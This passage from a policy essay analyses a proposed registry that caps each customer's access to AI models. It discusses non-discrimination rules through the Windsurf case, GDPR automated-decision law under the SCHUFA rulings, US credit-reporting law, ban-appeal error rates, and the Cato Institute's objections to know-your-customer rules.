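A per-customer limit gives providers another reason to refuse service, and they may already refuse too easily. Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argue that model developers should have to treat similar customers alike, as telephone and broadband companies have had to at times. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's models.

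In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the coding start-up Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end its direct access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was giving priority to lasting partnerships, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also sells a coding tool. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

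The proposed law would prohibit developers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality of service. Developers could still sell different tiers of service, and the law would make exceptions for unlawful activity, AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

A single cap for everyone could still favour the developers, even if it seemed to satisfy this rule. A company like Windsurf, if it served 50,000 programmers through one account, would reach an ordinary cap within hours. A developer's own coding tool uses the same model without buying it from anyone, so unless the registry counted internal use, the developer could serve as many programmers and report nothing. Customers would soon move to the developer's tool.

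The registry could avoid this by counting each programmer's use against their own or their employer's allowance, regardless of the tool. Windsurf would report its customers directly to the registry, so that Anthropic did not learn their names. A public body would also have to decide on larger allowances by published criteria, because if AI developers decided, a start-up would have to ask a competitor for the access it needed to grow.

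### SCHUFA and the automated refusal

Data protection law limits how far a registry in Europe could automate refusals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

*SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023) concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have been responsible under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the lender could have said that its own staff made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said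 that it only supplied a number.

A registry would fit this reasoning quite well. It would calculate each customer's total automatically, and a provider required to refuse any sale above the cap would rely completely on that total. The score that decides whether two accounts belong to the same person is even closer to SCHUFA's, because it is also an estimate of probability. Having an employee confirm each refusal would hardly change the result, since a strict rule would leave the provider no judgment to exercise.

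It is less clear that every refusal would affect a customer significantly. A freelance translator who loses access to every leading model for two weeks has a strong case, but someone who has to wait three days before making more pictures for fun has a weak one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had actually used her data.

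Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Consent would be a weak basis if every good provider demanded it. A law creating the registry would be the firmest basis, and it would have to guarantee safeguards such as human review. The GDPR protects only individuals, so that law would also need to give equivalent rights to businesses that reach their caps.

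### Whether US credit-reporting law applies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives Americans rights over files that others use to judge them, and it covers more than loans. A "consumer report" can include information about a consumer's character, personal characteristics or mode of living that a business uses to decide on a transaction the consumer started. A non-profit cooperative can be a consumer reporting agency. Banks already check new customers against shared records of mishandled accounts, and the companies that keep those records follow the Act.

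Someone suing the registry could argue that a record of heavy AI use describes their mode of living, and that providers use it to decide whether to serve them. The operator could reply that a count of purchases shows only how much of an allowance is left. No court seems to have decided the point, so Congress should settle it in the statute. The Act does not protect companies. It also excludes a provider's reports of its own dealings with a customer, but that exclusion would not cover totals that combine several providers' records.

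If the Act applied, a provider that refused a sale would have to tell the customer which registry had supplied the information. The customer could get a free copy of the record and dispute it, and the registry would normally have 30 days to investigate. That is too slow for a monthly cap, because the customer's allowance could reset before the registry finished.

### Why few reversals do not mean few errors

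Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed about 1,700 bans, according to Anthropic (2026). The reversals equal about 3.3 per cent of appeals and 0.12 per cent of all bans.

Neither percentage shows what share of the bans were wrong. Many innocent users may not have appealed, because opening an account with another company was easier. Some guilty users may have appealed because they had nothing to lose. The reviewers may have made mistakes, and some of the appeals may have concerned bans from an earlier period. The published figures are consistent with 2 per cent of the bans being wrong, in which case there were 29,000 wrongful bans and the appeals corrected about 6 per cent of them.

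To measure its error rate, a company would have to pick bans at random and have someone who did not make the original decision review each one. If 2 per cent of all bans were wrong, a review of 2,000 should find about 40 errors, and the estimate would usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. A registry could check its refusals and matches the same way and publish the results each year.

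An error in a shared record does more harm because the customer cannot go to another provider. Suppose each of five providers wrongly refuses 1 per cent of customers, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that all five wrongly refuse a given customer is one in 10 billion. If all five instead rely on one record that wrongly excludes 1 per cent of customers, then 100,000 of every 10 million customers lose access to all five.

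### Rules for notice, correction and expiry

A customer should get a warning at 80 per cent of the cap, so that a business can reduce its use before its software stops working. When a provider refuses a sale, the customer should see the total use recorded, the amount from each provider, the date the allowance resets and a way to appeal. Some of that use may belong to a stranger whose records the operator matched by mistake, so the notice should identify each account by its provider and the month it opened, without a name or email address.

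An employee with the authority to separate the records should look at an ordinary appeal within 24 hours and decide it within five working days. Hospitals and emergency services should get temporary access within an hour. The operator should have to prove that the accounts belong together, because a customer can't easily prove that they don't own a stranger's account.

For other customers, the operator could leave the disputed units out of the total until it decides the appeal. To get extra access, attackers would then dispute every refusal. The operator could discourage this by excluding disputed units only once every six months for each customer, and by deducting them from the next month's allowance if the appeal fails. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should inform every provider within an hour and not join the same records again without new evidence.

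Usage records could expire 90 days after the period ends, which leaves time for an appeal and an audit. Matches should lapse after a year unless the operator confirms them again. A provider that wants to warn others about a banned customer should have to renew the warning each year with evidence. EU law may require limits of this kind. In a second SCHUFA judgment, issued the same day as the main one, the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA could not keep records of people's release from old debts longer than the six months the public insolvency register kept them. It had kept them for three years.

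### The Cato Institute's objections

In November 2026 the Cato Institute listed eight premises behind know-your-customer rules for AI and disputed seven of them. It was arguing against a duty to identify and monitor customers, not against a cap on access, but a cap on named customers would require the same identity checks.

It questions whether anyone can separate risky work from ordinary work. Penetration testing, research on software flaws and routine patching could all count as "cyber-related activity", so providers would report every doubtful case and innovators might avoid security work. A cap avoids this problem for most customers because it depends on how much they use, whatever the purpose. But a security firm that wants a larger allowance would still have to describe its work, and someone would have to judge it.

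Cato also argues that governments have not properly tested the alternatives, such as raising penalties for cyber crime, giving investigators more money and helping potential victims improve their security. These measures are worth having with or without a cap. But penalties do little against attackers in countries that won't extradite them, while a provider can refuse a customer anywhere. Nobody has tested a shared cap on AI either, so its supporters have to show that it would add enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

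Cato cites the rule that banks report cash transactions above $10,000 as evidence that collecting more information need not help. It writes that in a single year the bank-reporting regime cost $59 billion in compliance and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the US tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. Other agencies can use the reports too, so the true yield is probably higher. More importantly, a cap does not depend on an official reading a report, because the registry blocks the sale. The comparison applies better to a duty to report suspicious customers, if legislators added one to the registry.

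The same prompt can come from someone testing a hospital's defences or from a gang planning to hold it to ransom. Cato argues that honest customers would tell the truth about themselves and criminals would lie. Criminals could also divide their work among accounts, providers and open-weight models, much as people divide cash deposits to stay under $10,000. A shared total would catch purchases divided among providers if the operator matched the accounts, but it would miss models run on the customer's own computer, so Cato's objection still applies to those.

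Cato fears that regulators would want providers to keep their logs for five years, as banks do with covered records. Researchers and journalists might stop asking how attacks work if they thought the government could read their questions. A registry would only need to record how much each customer uses, and it could delete those records after 90 days. Designs that hide the customer's identity would protect ordinary users further. Legislators could still extend the retention period or demand more data later, so the statute itself would have to limit both.

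Cato also expects weak enforcement. Agencies are short of staff and might pursue start-ups instead of foreign criminals, and the cost of compliance could protect the largest AI companies. Providers can refuse a sale without help from prosecutors, but catching providers that under-report would require them. To reduce the burden of compliance, legislators could exempt small providers that sell only weak models and require the public body to supply free reporting software. But if they exempted a small provider of a leading model, customers could use that provider to exceed the cap.

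Cato's last concern is that the government could turn providers into its agents, as the bank-reporting law lets the Treasury do with financial institutions. A statute could require officials to get a warrant before using the registry for anything other than the cap. It could also bar them from making providers search customers' conversations for the registry.

Cato does accept identity checks when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security work already operate roughly this way. A registry limited to such customers would avoid much of the dispute, but it would leave out nearly everyone whose purchases would be added up under a general cap.
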